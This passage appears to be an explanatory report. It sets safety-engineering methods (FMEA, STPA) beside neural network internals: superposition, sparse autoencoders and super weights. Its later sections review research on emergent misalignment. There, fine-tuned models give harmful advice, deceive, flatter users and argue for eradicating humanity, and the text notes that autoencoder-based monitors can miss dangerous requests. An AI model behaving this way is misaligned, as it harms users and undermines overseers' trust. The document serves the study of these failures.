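Leveson and Thomas accept that these assumptions were true, or close enough, for older electromechanical systems. They argue that software lets engineers build systems too complex for the assumptions to hold, and that accidents then arise from interactions among components that all meet their requirements. Software also doesn't fail at random as a worn seal does, so an analyst can't assign it a failure probability in the same way.

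Their list is stricter than analysis by parts requires. The metal units in the earlier example exchanged heat in both directions, so they were neither independent nor free of feedback, but an engineer who knew the rates could still calculate the result. The criticism therefore applies most strongly to methods that list component failures and combine their probabilities, and less to an analysis that also studies what passes through each interface.

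### The loss of Mars Polar Lander

Leveson and Thomas use the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in December 1999 as an example. The spacecraft used engines to slow its descent. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown. To prevent damage, the software was supposed to shut the engines down as soon as the spacecraft landed.

The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded during the descent. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements did not mention it. Leveson and Thomas suggest that the requirements may have left it out because the software wasn't supposed to be running at that point. The programmers had started it early to spread the load on the processor. The software treated a false signal as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*, the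 lander would have hit the ground at about 50 miles per hour.

This account is probable but not certain. A review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory investigated the accident and published the *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000). According to *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* (SpaceNews), the board found compelling evidence of a premature shutdown, but no flight data confirmed it and other causes remained possible.

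Leveson and Thomas ask which component failed. The sensors behaved as expected, the engines stopped on command, and the software did what its requirements specified. The Los Angeles Times blamed a software flaw, which is also reasonable if "flaw" includes a missing requirement. Leveson and Thomas also write that decompositional analysis cannot identify such causes, which seems too strong here. An analyst using FMEA could have listed "sensor signals touchdown too early" with the effect "engines stop in flight". But an analyst who looked only for departures from the specification could easily have missed this problem.

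Other accidents combine a faulty part with parts that work as designed. *Identify Safety Issues in Integration of Complex Digital Systems* (Wilkinson, Hall and colleagues, including Leveson, 2020), a study for the FAA, describes a Qantas Airbus A330 that suddenly pitched down near Learmonth, Australia, in 2008. A faulty sensor unit had sent the flight control system spikes of wrong data about the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and the system acted on them. Fifty-three people went to hospital, 12 of them with serious injuries. Wilkinson and colleagues note that the flight control system did not adequately check whether the data were reasonable. They consider it typical of accidents caused by system integration that later components respond to an error exactly as their designers intended.

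### How STPA models control and feedback

Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Her slide presentation *Safety Analysis in Early Concept Development and Requirements Generation* describes the change as a move from making components more reliable to enforcing safe behaviour. Thomas's *STPA Introduction* (2020) likewise presents safety as a control problem.

The analyst first identifies the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws a control structure, which is a diagram of feedback loops. Each loop has a controller (a person, an organisation or a program), a controlled process, the commands the controller can give, and the feedback it receives. The analyst then examines how each command could be unsafe. The controller might omit it, give it when it shouldn't, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, continue it for too long,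 or stop it too soon. Finally, the analyst works out why each case might occur.

For the lander, the controller is the descent software, the command is "shut down the engines", and the feedback comes from the leg sensors. Shutting down above the surface is unsafe. An analyst who asks why the software might do that will readily think of false feedback, and can then ask when the sensors could produce it. The analyst can reach this scenario without assuming that any component has failed. The example benefits from hindsight, since the analyst already knows which command to examine.

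Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons STPA found every scenario that traditional methods found and many more, at lower cost. They developed and teach the method, and they refer readers to presentations at their own workshops for the evidence.

### Why STPA still needs known controllers and channels

STPA still requires analysts to divide the system. Before they can examine a command, they have to identify who or what gives it, what receives it and how feedback returns. The control structure diagram can start out very abstract and gain detail later, but analysts can still overlook a channel that is missing from it.

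The handbook gives an example of how this could happen. In 2013, two lithium-ion batteries on airliners malfunctioned within two weeks, although the manufacturer had estimated that a battery cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. The aircraft had a system that opened valves to direct smoke away from the cabin. When a battery malfunctioned, the unit that powered this system also shut down, and the valves couldn't move. A control diagram that showed the commands to the valves but not their power supply would have left out this connection between the battery and the valves.

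STPA therefore drops some of the assumptions Leveson criticises, such as independence and the absence of feedback, but it still requires a reasonably complete list of controllers and channels. An analyst can treat a large program, or a whole neural network, as one controller and study the commands it sends. This is sensible for many hazards, but it does not show how to divide the program or network itself into parts.

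Engineers can also make the assumptions at each interface explicit. In assume-guarantee reasoning, which Rushby describes in 2011, they prove that component A has a certain property as long as its surroundings meet a stated condition, and then prove that component B meets that condition. Finding the conditions is the hard part. Rushby used an automated checker to find four conditions that a common safety design relied on. In this design, two identical processors do the same calculation and shut down if their answers differ. In one dangerous case, two healthy processors received different wrong inputs and happened to calculate the same wrong answer. Designers can prevent this by comparing the inputs as well as the answers.

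Separating software in this way takes money and effort. Each switch between partitions takes processor time, and Rushby puts the configuration data for an integrated avionics system at many megabytes. The FAA also expects partitioning software to meet at least the standard of the most critical software it separates. Two pumps in different buildings get much of the same protection from their locations alone. Analysis by parts can work in either setting because its basic requirement is that interactions between parts are limited. Physical separation often limits them with little added expense or effort, while software designers have to build, check and maintain the limits.

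## Distributed representation, polysemantic neurons and superposition

A trained network has no enforced partitions like those in an avionics computer, and it usually uses the same neurons and weights for many purposes. Three terms for this sharing are easy to confuse. In a distributed representation, many units together encode each item, and each unit helps to encode many items. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite at right angles to one another. A network can have all three properties, but their consequences differ. A polysemantic neuron can respond to features that never disturb one another, whereas features in superposition overlap, so one can distort the reading of another, an effect called feature interference.

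### Distributed codes

The idea of distributed representation became prominent in 1986, when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and his co-authors discussed how several units could jointly represent a concept. As Barez and colleagues note, Hinton also showed in the same year that networks could learn such representations through training.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with 16 items, one for each combination of four shapes and four colours. A local code has one neuron for each combination, such as "red triangle", so it needs 16 neurons. A code with one neuron for each shape and one for each colour needs eight. A binary code gives each item its own pattern of active and inactive neurons and needs only four, because 2⁴ = 16. Researchers have called both of the shorter codes "distributed".

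The two codes behave differently when two items appear together. Suppose the binary code for a red triangle is 0011 and the code for a blue square is 0101. If a neuron is active whenever either item would activate it, the result is 0111, which is the code for a different item. The eight-neuron code would correctly represent red, blue, triangle and square, but not which colour belongs to which shape. A very compact code therefore works best when items rarely occur together.

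### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Suppose a layer with two neurons represents whether a text is in French and whether it contains program code. The simplest arrangement gives each feature its own neuron. If that arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, French becomes the direction (0.71, 0.71) and program code becomes (−0.71, 0.71), so both neurons respond to both features.

A French text that contains program code gives the activations (0, 1.41). A later layer can read a feature by taking the dot product of the activations and the feature's direction, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The result is 0.71 × 0 + 0.71 × 1.41 = 1 for French and also 1 for program code. Both readings are correct because the two directions are still orthogonal. The representation is fully distributed and both neurons are polysemantic, but there is no superposition.

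Such a rotation doesn't change the computation in the residual stream if the surrounding weights rotate too, but it does in an MLP, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. This difference also affects tests of modularity.

Polysemantic neurons can arise by chance even in networks with at least as many neurons as features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes work by Lecomte and colleagues on such networks. The random starting weights could favour the same neuron for several features, and training could then preserve that arrangement.

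People also find patterns in neurons too easily. In another experiment in the survey, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators the sentences that most strongly activated individual coordinates of the language model BERT, one set per coordinate. The annotators found a pattern in 80% of these sets and in 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of randomly chosen groups of sentences. A list of topics that activate a neuron is therefore weak evidence about how the network stores its features.

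### The toy models

The current account of superposition comes from the experiments of Elhage and colleagues. They trained networks on artificial data, so they knew every feature in advance. Each input was a list x of feature values. Each value was zero with a set probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to compress this list into a shorter vector h and then reconstruct it:

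h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of learned offsets. Training reduced the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features.

In one set of runs, the network had 20 features and five dimensions, and each feature was 70% as important as the one before. When every feature was active on every input, the network stored the five most important features in orthogonal directions and dropped the other 15. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, often in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. A version without the ReLU stored only five features at every level of sparsity.

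A case with two features and one dimension shows why sparsity matters. Suppose each feature is independently active, with value 1, on a fraction p of inputs. The network could store one feature and always output zero for the other, with an average squared error of p. Or it could store them in opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂, and read them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). These readings are exact unless both features are active. Then h and both readings are zero, so the average squared error is 2p². If each feature is active 1% of the time, sharing the dimension reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002, but if each is active more than half the time, storing only one gives a smaller error.

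Elhage and colleagues found that a model could switch abruptly from dropping a feature to storing it in a shared dimension, because a small change in sparsity or importance could make a different arrangement the best one. In larger runs, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, features formed opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results, but Elhage and colleagues thought the exact shapes might be partly peculiar to their toy model.

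*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives a theory in which a narrow network represents some features and drops others, even when all of them have identical statistics. As the network gets wider, the number of features it represents rises continuously until every feature has a direction. The loss then depends on width in a different way.

Networks can also compute with features in superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Separate circuits would have needed two neurons per feature, or 200 in total. When the features were sparse, more than 40 of them shared the network's neurons.

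Whether such sharing appears depends on how training penalises errors. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026, reviewed by Shi and colleagues) trained networks with 50 neurons to apply ReLU to each of 100 features. A network trained on squared error handled half the features and ignored the rest. A network trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, handled all of them approximately. In this second network, each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. An engineer analysing the failure of one of its neurons would have to consider at least 10 functions.

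### How features interfere

Consider three features stored in a plane, in directions of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of the vectors is −1/2. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, then h = w₁ and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU replaces the negative readings with zero, so the output is 1, 0 and 0, which exactly matches the feature strengths.

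If features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, then h = w₁ + w₂. The reading for each is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half its true strength. If all three features are equally active, their directions cancel and h is zero, so no method of reading h could distinguish this input from one with no active features.

When two features are active, h still contains enough information for a decoder built to assume that at least one feature is inactive to calculate both strengths correctly, but the toy model's single step is too simple to do this. The same trade-off exists in larger layers. Shi and colleagues report that, for a single fixed linear map to read any combination of active features accurately, the layer's width must grow nearly with the square of the number active at once. If the decoder instead searches for the fewest active features that could produce each h, the width can grow roughly in proportion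 to that number.

More dimensions leave more room. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the number of almost orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In a layer with 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, two random directions of length 1 have a dot product that averages zero and has a typical size of

1/√768 ≈ 0.036

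Each of the other active features adds an error of about this size to a reading. Because the errors have random signs, they partly cancel. The typical total error from 100 other features of strength 1 is √100 × 0.036 ≈ 0.36.

Suppose a later layer treats a feature as present if its reading is above 0.5. With 100 active features, about 8% of the inactive ones would exceed this threshold by accident. If 100,000 features were stored, there would be more than 8,000 false positives and at most 100 true ones. With ten active features, the typical error would be 0.11, and there would be fewer than one false positive on average. A layer can therefore store a very large number of features as long as few are active at once.

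Arranging the directions better can reduce their typical overlap only slightly. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared dot products, summed over all ordered pairs of distinct directions, total at least d(d − m)/m. With 10,000 features in 768 dimensions, even the best arrangement has a typical overlap of about 0.035. But a network can reduce the harm from overlap by assigning overlapping directions to features that rarely occur together.

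Random cancellation offers little protection against an attacker. If someone could activate 100 random features whose overlaps with a target were all positive, the error would be about 2.9 instead of 0.36. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy models' vulnerability to small, deliberately chosen input changes more than tripled as superposition formed. When Stevinson and colleagues gave a synthetic classifier one dimension for each class, its directions became orthogonal and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. The evidence for large networks is less direct, but a safety analyst could not use the typical error as a limit on how much one feature affects another.

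Overlap can also be useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) trained a small network to compress lists of the words that appear in internet texts. Arranging words by how often they occurred together produced clusters of related meanings and circular patterns, similar to structures in real language models. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* argues, from a fairly small set of features that people had also rated, that language models use overlap to encode relations between concepts. If so, related features may interfere most, which would make some interference easier to predict.

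Features in superposition can also form separate groups. In the toy models, features were often arranged in pairs, triangles and pentagons that occupied orthogonal subspaces, so they interfered within a group but not between groups. This resembles Simon's near-decomposable systems, and a network with heavy superposition could in principle still have modules.

### Why changing one feature affects others

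Overlap also makes it hard to change a network's treatment of one feature alone. Suppose a layer multiplies h by a weight matrix W, and an engineer wants to change the output when feature A is active. The most direct edit is a rank-one change:

W′ = W + u aᵀ

Here a is the direction of feature A, with length 1, and u is the change the engineer wants in the output. If only A is active, with strength 1, the output changes by u. If only feature B is active, with direction b, the output changes by

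(W′ − W) b = u (a · b)

The unwanted effect is proportional to the overlap between A and B. If the overlap is 0.036, B's output changes 3.6% as much as A's. If A and B are related and overlap by 0.4, B's output changes 40% as much. In the plane with three features, B's output changes half as much as A's, in the opposite direction.

The engineer could try to protect B by replacing a with another vector v, chosen so that v · a = 1 and v · b = 0. The three directions in the plane add up to zero, so v · c must equal −1 for the third feature, C. The edit no longer affects B, but it affects C twice as much as before. In a layer with 768 dimensions, an engineer can protect at most 767 independent directions while still changing A. If the layer stores many more features than that, a fixed linear edit generally can't change A without affecting some of the others.

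Ordinary training makes similar edits. A gradient step on one input vector h adds a rank-one matrix to a weight matrix, with h in the place of a. This changes the output for every other input whose vector overlaps h. Vectors can overlap because of superposition or because the inputs share a feature, so an off-target effect does not prove that features interfere. Some researchers think feature overlap contributes to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples produces broadly harmful behaviour.

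### Lost neurons and super weights

Spreading a function over many neurons can protect it if some of them stop working. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, calculated how many losses a network can tolerate without retraining. For a network with one layer of neurons, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, the safe number is

N_fail ≤ (ε − ε′) / w_max

where ε is the largest acceptable error, ε′ is the largest error of the intact network, and w_max is the size of the largest weight between a neuron and the output. Losing a neuron can change the output by no more than its weight. If the acceptable error is 0.10, the intact network's error is 0.02, and no weight exceeds 0.01, the network can lose any eight neurons. If one weight is 0.1, the formula doesn't guarantee that it can lose even one.

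This tolerance depends on spare capacity. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui point out that a network with the minimum number of neurons for its required accuracy can't lose any of them. They also distinguish a neuron that stops from one that sends arbitrary values. If those values are unbounded, a single neuron sending them can ruin the output of any network.

Experiments suggest that single neurons can matter less in larger language models. Gurnee and colleagues (2023), whose work Shi and colleagues review, found that ablating a single neuron that responded to French text raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion.

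In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Yu and colleagues found that a model with about seven billion weights could become unable to produce coherent text after they removed just one, which they called a super weight. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights did far less damage.

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's formula does not apply directly to such models, because their neurons can produce much larger values. But it shows that fault tolerance depends on the most influential component, not the average one. An engineer who ablated 1,000 weights without noticeable harm could not conclude that the next one was safe to remove.

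A network can tolerate the loss of some neurons even if its functions are not separate. An aircraft with two hydraulic lines can lose one without affecting its radio, but when a network's functions share neurons, losing some of those neurons may slightly weaken many functions at once. A test of any one function might not detect the change.

### How well superposition describes large models

Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. One argument for it is that these models have information about very many things that each come up rarely. Elhage and colleagues observe that these include people whose names probably appear less than once in a million tokens. The toy models show that training can favour superposition when there are many rare features, but they do not show how much of it a particular language model contains.

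More direct evidence comes from compound words. Shi and colleagues report that Gurnee and colleagues found early-layer neurons that responded both to a compound and to unrelated phrases. The sum of three neurons' activations separated one compound almost perfectly from other combinations of its tokens. A distributed code in superposition would produce this result, but the researchers did not try to show that the layer stored more features than it had neurons.

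In the toy model of Liu and colleagues (2025), loss falls in proportion to 1/width when superposition is strong. They tested this relationship on openly available language models and obtained an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, fairly close to the predicted 1. However, they counted each token in the vocabulary as a feature and examined only the final part of the model, which turns the residual stream into scores for the next token. Their result therefore provides little evidence about features in the middle layers.

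Some representations don't fit the picture of one feature per direction. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. Other researchers have shown that compressing 12 correlated features, each with its own direction, can also produce a circle, so it is unclear which description is correct. Yıldırım (2026) found little sign that superposition was necessary in a network that forecasts time series, but studied only one model at one location.

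According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition and how much from rotated features or chance. The evidence makes some superposition in language models likely, but it does not show engineers how many features a model has or set a limit on how strongly those features interfere.

### What sparse autoencoders recover and miss

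If features overlap, researchers can't find them by examining neurons one at a time. The most common alternative is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of the first:

z = ReLU(Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

Here h is an activation vector from the model and z is a much longer list. Training adjusts U, b, D and c to make ĥ close to h while keeping most entries of z at zero. The autoencoder describes each activation as a sum of a few columns of D, and each column is a candidate direction for a feature. Researchers call the entries of z latents rather than features because they may not match features that the model uses.

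Researchers have trained very large autoencoders, including one with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. They choose the number of latents, so it is not a count of the model's features.

Removing some latents can usefully change a model's behaviour. In an experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify people's professions, using data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person examined 67 latents that influenced the classifier and removed 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 24% to 76%. Removing 55 random latents left it at 24%. The person already knew which false cue to look for, so the experiment does not show that the method would reveal an unexpected one.

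Games allow a stricter test because researchers know the state of the board. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on a network that had learned from chess games. The best autoencoders scored 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well single latents identify properties of the board. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect each property, scored 0.98, so the information was in the activations but the autoencoders isolated only part of it.

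An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two popular autoencoder designs reproduced about 67% of the variation in the activations but closely matched only three of the directions. Another design recovered nearly all of them in the same test. Researchers don't have the true directions to check against when they study a real model.

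Training an autoencoder to keep few latents active causes other errors. Makelov and colleagues (2025) generated data from two features and found that an autoencoder with 1,000 latents could score better on the training objective than the best one with two. Such splitting can make one feature look like many. A latent may also fail to activate on some examples of its feature. In the model Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues (2025) found a latent for words that begin with S that did not activate on "short", because a latent for that word activated in its place. A monitor that relied on a latent for dangerous requests could similarly miss some of them.

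Autoencoders also leave part of every activation unexplained, and this remainder can affect behaviour. Marks and colleagues severely disrupted the model when they removed the unexplained part of the residual stream. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) applied a related method, which replaces the MLPs with sparse features, to an 18-layer language model, and 39% of the influence they traced from input to output passed through the method's errors. An engineer who used such features as a list of parts would have to add the remainder as another part, without knowing what it does.

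## How fine-tuning one behaviour changes others

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. Afterwards, the model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for eradicating humanity. The experiment introduced the effect now known as emergent misalignment.

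How often emergent misalignment occurs depends on the questions asked. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed before the experiment. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish, which would show that fine-tuning had damaged the model but not that it had made the model malicious.

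Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which the user asked for insecure code as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The code was nearly identical in both training sets, so it could not explain the effect by itself. The requests differed in what they implied about why anyone would write such code. An engineer who compared only the answers in the two sets would have had no reason to expect different results.

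### Better measurements and failed replications

Domingues and colleagues count a behaviour as emergent misalignment only if fine-tuning caused it, both the question and the harmful content fall outside the subject of the training data, and it is not merely a loss of ability. So a model trained on bad medical advice does not meet the definition just by giving more bad medical advice.

Their benchmark, EMERGE, measures eight behaviours separately: toxic content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, false statements of fact, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It has 3,202 test items, about 400 for each behaviour. When the researchers test a model, they leave out items on the same subject as its training set, such as requests for malware if the model was trained on insecure code. They compare each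 fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning.

They applied the benchmark to eight models and 13 training sets. For 12 of the sets, they trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers in place of bad ones. The controls showed almost no increase in misaligned behaviour, so neither training on a narrow subject nor the wording of the test questions could explain the effect.

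Models that misbehaved at nearly the same overall rate often did so in different ways. At a rate of 20%, one model's misbehaviour could be mostly sycophancy and another's mostly dangerous instructions, which a safety analyst would treat as different hazards. However, Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each set, so some of the differences may be due to chance variation between training runs.

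Good and bad training data do not always differ so clearly in their effects. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on real answers to chemistry questions from a public website. The answers with the most downvotes caused more misalignment, but those with the most upvotes also caused some. Nadaf tried to reproduce the insecure-code contrast in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the teaching version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, the opposite of the original pattern. Nadaf also cites Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), who found that emergent misalignment was largely absent across openly available models.

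Claims about how easily developers can reverse the effect have also weakened. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Misalignment rose in the first phase, dropped after only 40 safe examples in the second, and stayed low in the third, suggesting that the safe advice had made the model resistant to further misalignment. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the third phase made the model misaligned again. They conclude that response length explains much of the apparent rapid realignment, although their results show this more clearly for the resistance in the third phase than for the drop in the second.

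Rao and colleagues reproduced the original misalignment, but they could not reproduce a proposed internal warning sign, a sudden turn in the direction of the LoRA weights during training. The turn appeared in the first phase but not in the later ones, so a developer could not rely on it to detect a change in behaviour.

### Interference and shared mechanisms as explanations

Side effects like these could come from feature interference, if the network has separate features for insecure code and for contempt towards people, and the directions of these features overlap. Alternatively, both behaviours might depend on a shared internal variable, such as how malicious the author of the text seems to be. Training on insecure code would then change this variable and everything that depends on it.

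The two explanations make different predictions. As with a rank-one edit, interference changes each other behaviour in proportion to the overlap between directions, and about half of the overlaps between unrelated features are negative. Some behaviours should therefore get worse and others better. With eight independent behaviours, all eight would get worse in only one case out of 2⁸ = 256. If the behaviours instead depend on one variable p, and behaviour k depends on it with strength c_k, then a change Δp in the variable changes behaviour k by

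c_k Δp

Every behaviour with a positive c_k now changes in the same direction, and holding p constant prevents all of the changes.

Both explanations could be partly right. Fine-tuning on insecure code might shift p only because the direction for security flaws overlaps with the direction for p. An experiment that finds a shared variable therefore does not rule out interference as the reason that variable shifted.

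*Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) develops the interference account in detail for a different side effect, the loss of general abilities when developers fine-tune a model for one task. In the paper's explanation, any two features rarely occur together in general text, so training keeps their directions nearly orthogonal. In a narrow training set, the same two features may occur together in almost every example. The model then gains little from distinguishing them, so fine-tuning moves their directions closer together.

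The damage appears when the model processes general text again, where the features occur separately but now interfere more strongly. If the correct next token scores 0.3 higher than a competitor and interference adds 0.4 to the competitor's score, the model outputs the wrong token.

Chen and colleagues designed a training method that limits changes in these leads. Across three model families and 14 tasks, it outperformed existing methods both at learning the new task and at preserving general abilities. The method is useful in practice, but its success is only modest evidence for the theory, because limiting changes in the output scores could help whatever caused them. The theory also explains errors better than it explains malice. Random interference should produce scattered wrong words, whereas an emergently misaligned model gives fluent answers with a consistently bad character.

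### Removing and adding a persona subspace

Nadaf tested the shared-mechanism explanation most directly. The experiments start from a "persona", the kind of speaker the model represents as producing the text. Nadaf ran the same response through the model twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the same speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected only the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this for many responses and kept the few directions in activation space that captured most of the difference.

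These persona directions were similar across four unrelated subjects, including code, medicine and sport. The average overlap between subjects was 0.513, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random subspaces of the same size would score about 0.0008. The overlap with a subspace for writing style was only 0.182, so the persona directions mostly did not represent tone. Nadaf found them in the model before any misalignment training, so training did not have to create the connection between subjects.

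In the main experiment, Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning. If the columns of U are orthogonal directions of length 1 that span the subspace, the operation is

h′ = h − UUᵀh

Fine-tuning on bad advice produced misaligned answers 27.7% of the time without this intervention and 0.0% with it. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Nadaf then added the persona direction to the original model, which had received no harmful training. As the strength increased, the misalignment rate rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while nearly all the answers stayed coherent. Adding a random vector of the same length had no effect.

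A third experiment applied the same projection to the gradient, which prevented the weight matrices from learning to write along the persona directions. The misalignment rate was 26.6%, against 26.7% without the projection. Training may have changed other directions, which later parts of the network converted into persona activity. The experiments are not perfectly comparable, because the first trained seven types of weight matrix and the third trained only two. But a developer who checked for weight changes along the persona directions and blocked them would not have prevented the misalignment.

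The drop to 0.0% is less impressive because the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour. Its score for giving the bad advice in its training data fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The projection may have removed a disposition that both behaviours share, or it may have left the model unable to represent any bad character, including the one it was supposed to imitate. Nadaf did not run the test that could distinguish these possibilities. The random control was also weak because it matched the number of directions removed but not the amount of activity they carried, and a few random directions out of 5,120 usually carry very little.

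Adding the subspace avoids these objections. It shows that persona activity is enough to make a model misaligned, much as an instruction to play a villain might be, but not that fine-tuning works the same way. When Nadaf removed the subspace from an already misaligned model, only 36% of the misalignment went away (uncertainty range about 17% to 52%). Either other mechanisms produced the rest, or the removal worked less well at that stage.

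*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports a similar partial result. In a model trained on bad medical advice, ablating the persona direction found there cut misalignment from about 21% to about 10%, while random ablation left it near 22%. Ablating a direction from a different kind of harmful training did not remove the behaviour. If all harmful fine-tuning strengthened exactly the same variable, ablating that direction should have worked too.

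Several related variables would fit the evidence better than a single one. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare four models before and after harmful fine-tuning. The fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, deception, manipulation and "jailbreak" personas (characters people use to talk a model out of its safety rules), and weakened features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. Increasing a single feature in an aligned model could raise its misalignment rate to as much as 62%, and adjusting features in misaligned models brought their rates almost back to normal. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. If different training sets strengthen different mixtures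 of such features, that could also explain why EMERGE found different patterns of misbehaviour despite similar overall rates.

### Attention heads in three fine-tuned models

Even when models share a direction in their activations, different components may produce it in each model. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for common components in three versions of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B. One was trained on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous advice about extreme sports.

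For each of the three misaligned versions, they found the direction that separated misaligned from aligned answers at one layer in the middle of the network. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the misaligned version into the original model and measured how far this moved the activations along that direction. They tested 368 heads this way and listed the five with the largest effect. Three heads appeared on all three lists. If each list had been five heads chosen at random, the expected number in common would have been about 0.001.

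The researchers next ran each misaligned version, replacing the outputs of its top five heads with those from the same heads in the original model.

| Training data | Misaligned answers, no replacement | Five top heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

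The random heads came from the same layers as the top five, so the importance of those layers alone does not explain the result. Haseeb and Tahir also transferred the outputs of the three common heads between versions. On average, the transferred outputs reproduced between 59% and 119% of the effect of the version's own heads on its preference for misaligned answers, so the heads have similar effects in all three models.

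The evidence comes from only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. For the medical version, the reduction of 16 percentage points has a confidence interval of about 6 to 27 points. All three versions started from the same original model, and any fine-tuning could easily change that model's behaviour through heads that already influenced its tone or character. The overlap is therefore weak evidence about models with different starting weights. Between 11% and 23% of answers remained misaligned, so the five heads are not the whole mechanism.

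This result complicates analysis by parts. A head that contributes to misbehaviour after training on medicine, finance and sport would appear in three rows of an FMEA table, each with a different harmful effect. An engineer could inspect the head once for all three effects, but couldn't replace or retrain it to address one without considering the others.

### What interference still explains

Few experiments have directly tested interference as a cause of emergent misalignment. Zhang and colleagues cite one by Minegishi and colleagues (2026), who measured how closely training examples resembled a harmful direction inside the model and found that this similarity pushed the model's answers towards that direction. The result is consistent with interference, but similarity alone can't establish it, because training examples could also resemble a harmful direction by actually containing the harmful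 feature.

Tests based on shared components have the same problem. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on one task harms performance on a second task more when the two share more components. It also proposes freezing those components during training on the first task to see whether performance on the second recovers. A recovery would show that the components matter, but both explanations predict that they do.

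Across models, the amount of overlap between two tasks is also a poor guide to how much fine-tuning on one affects the other. The same study fine-tuned models to judge whether Yelp reviews were positive or negative, then tested them on a similar task with film reviews. In GPT-2, the tasks shared about 45% of their components, and performance on film reviews rose by 47%. In Llama-2-7B, they shared about 17%, and performance rose by 94.5%.

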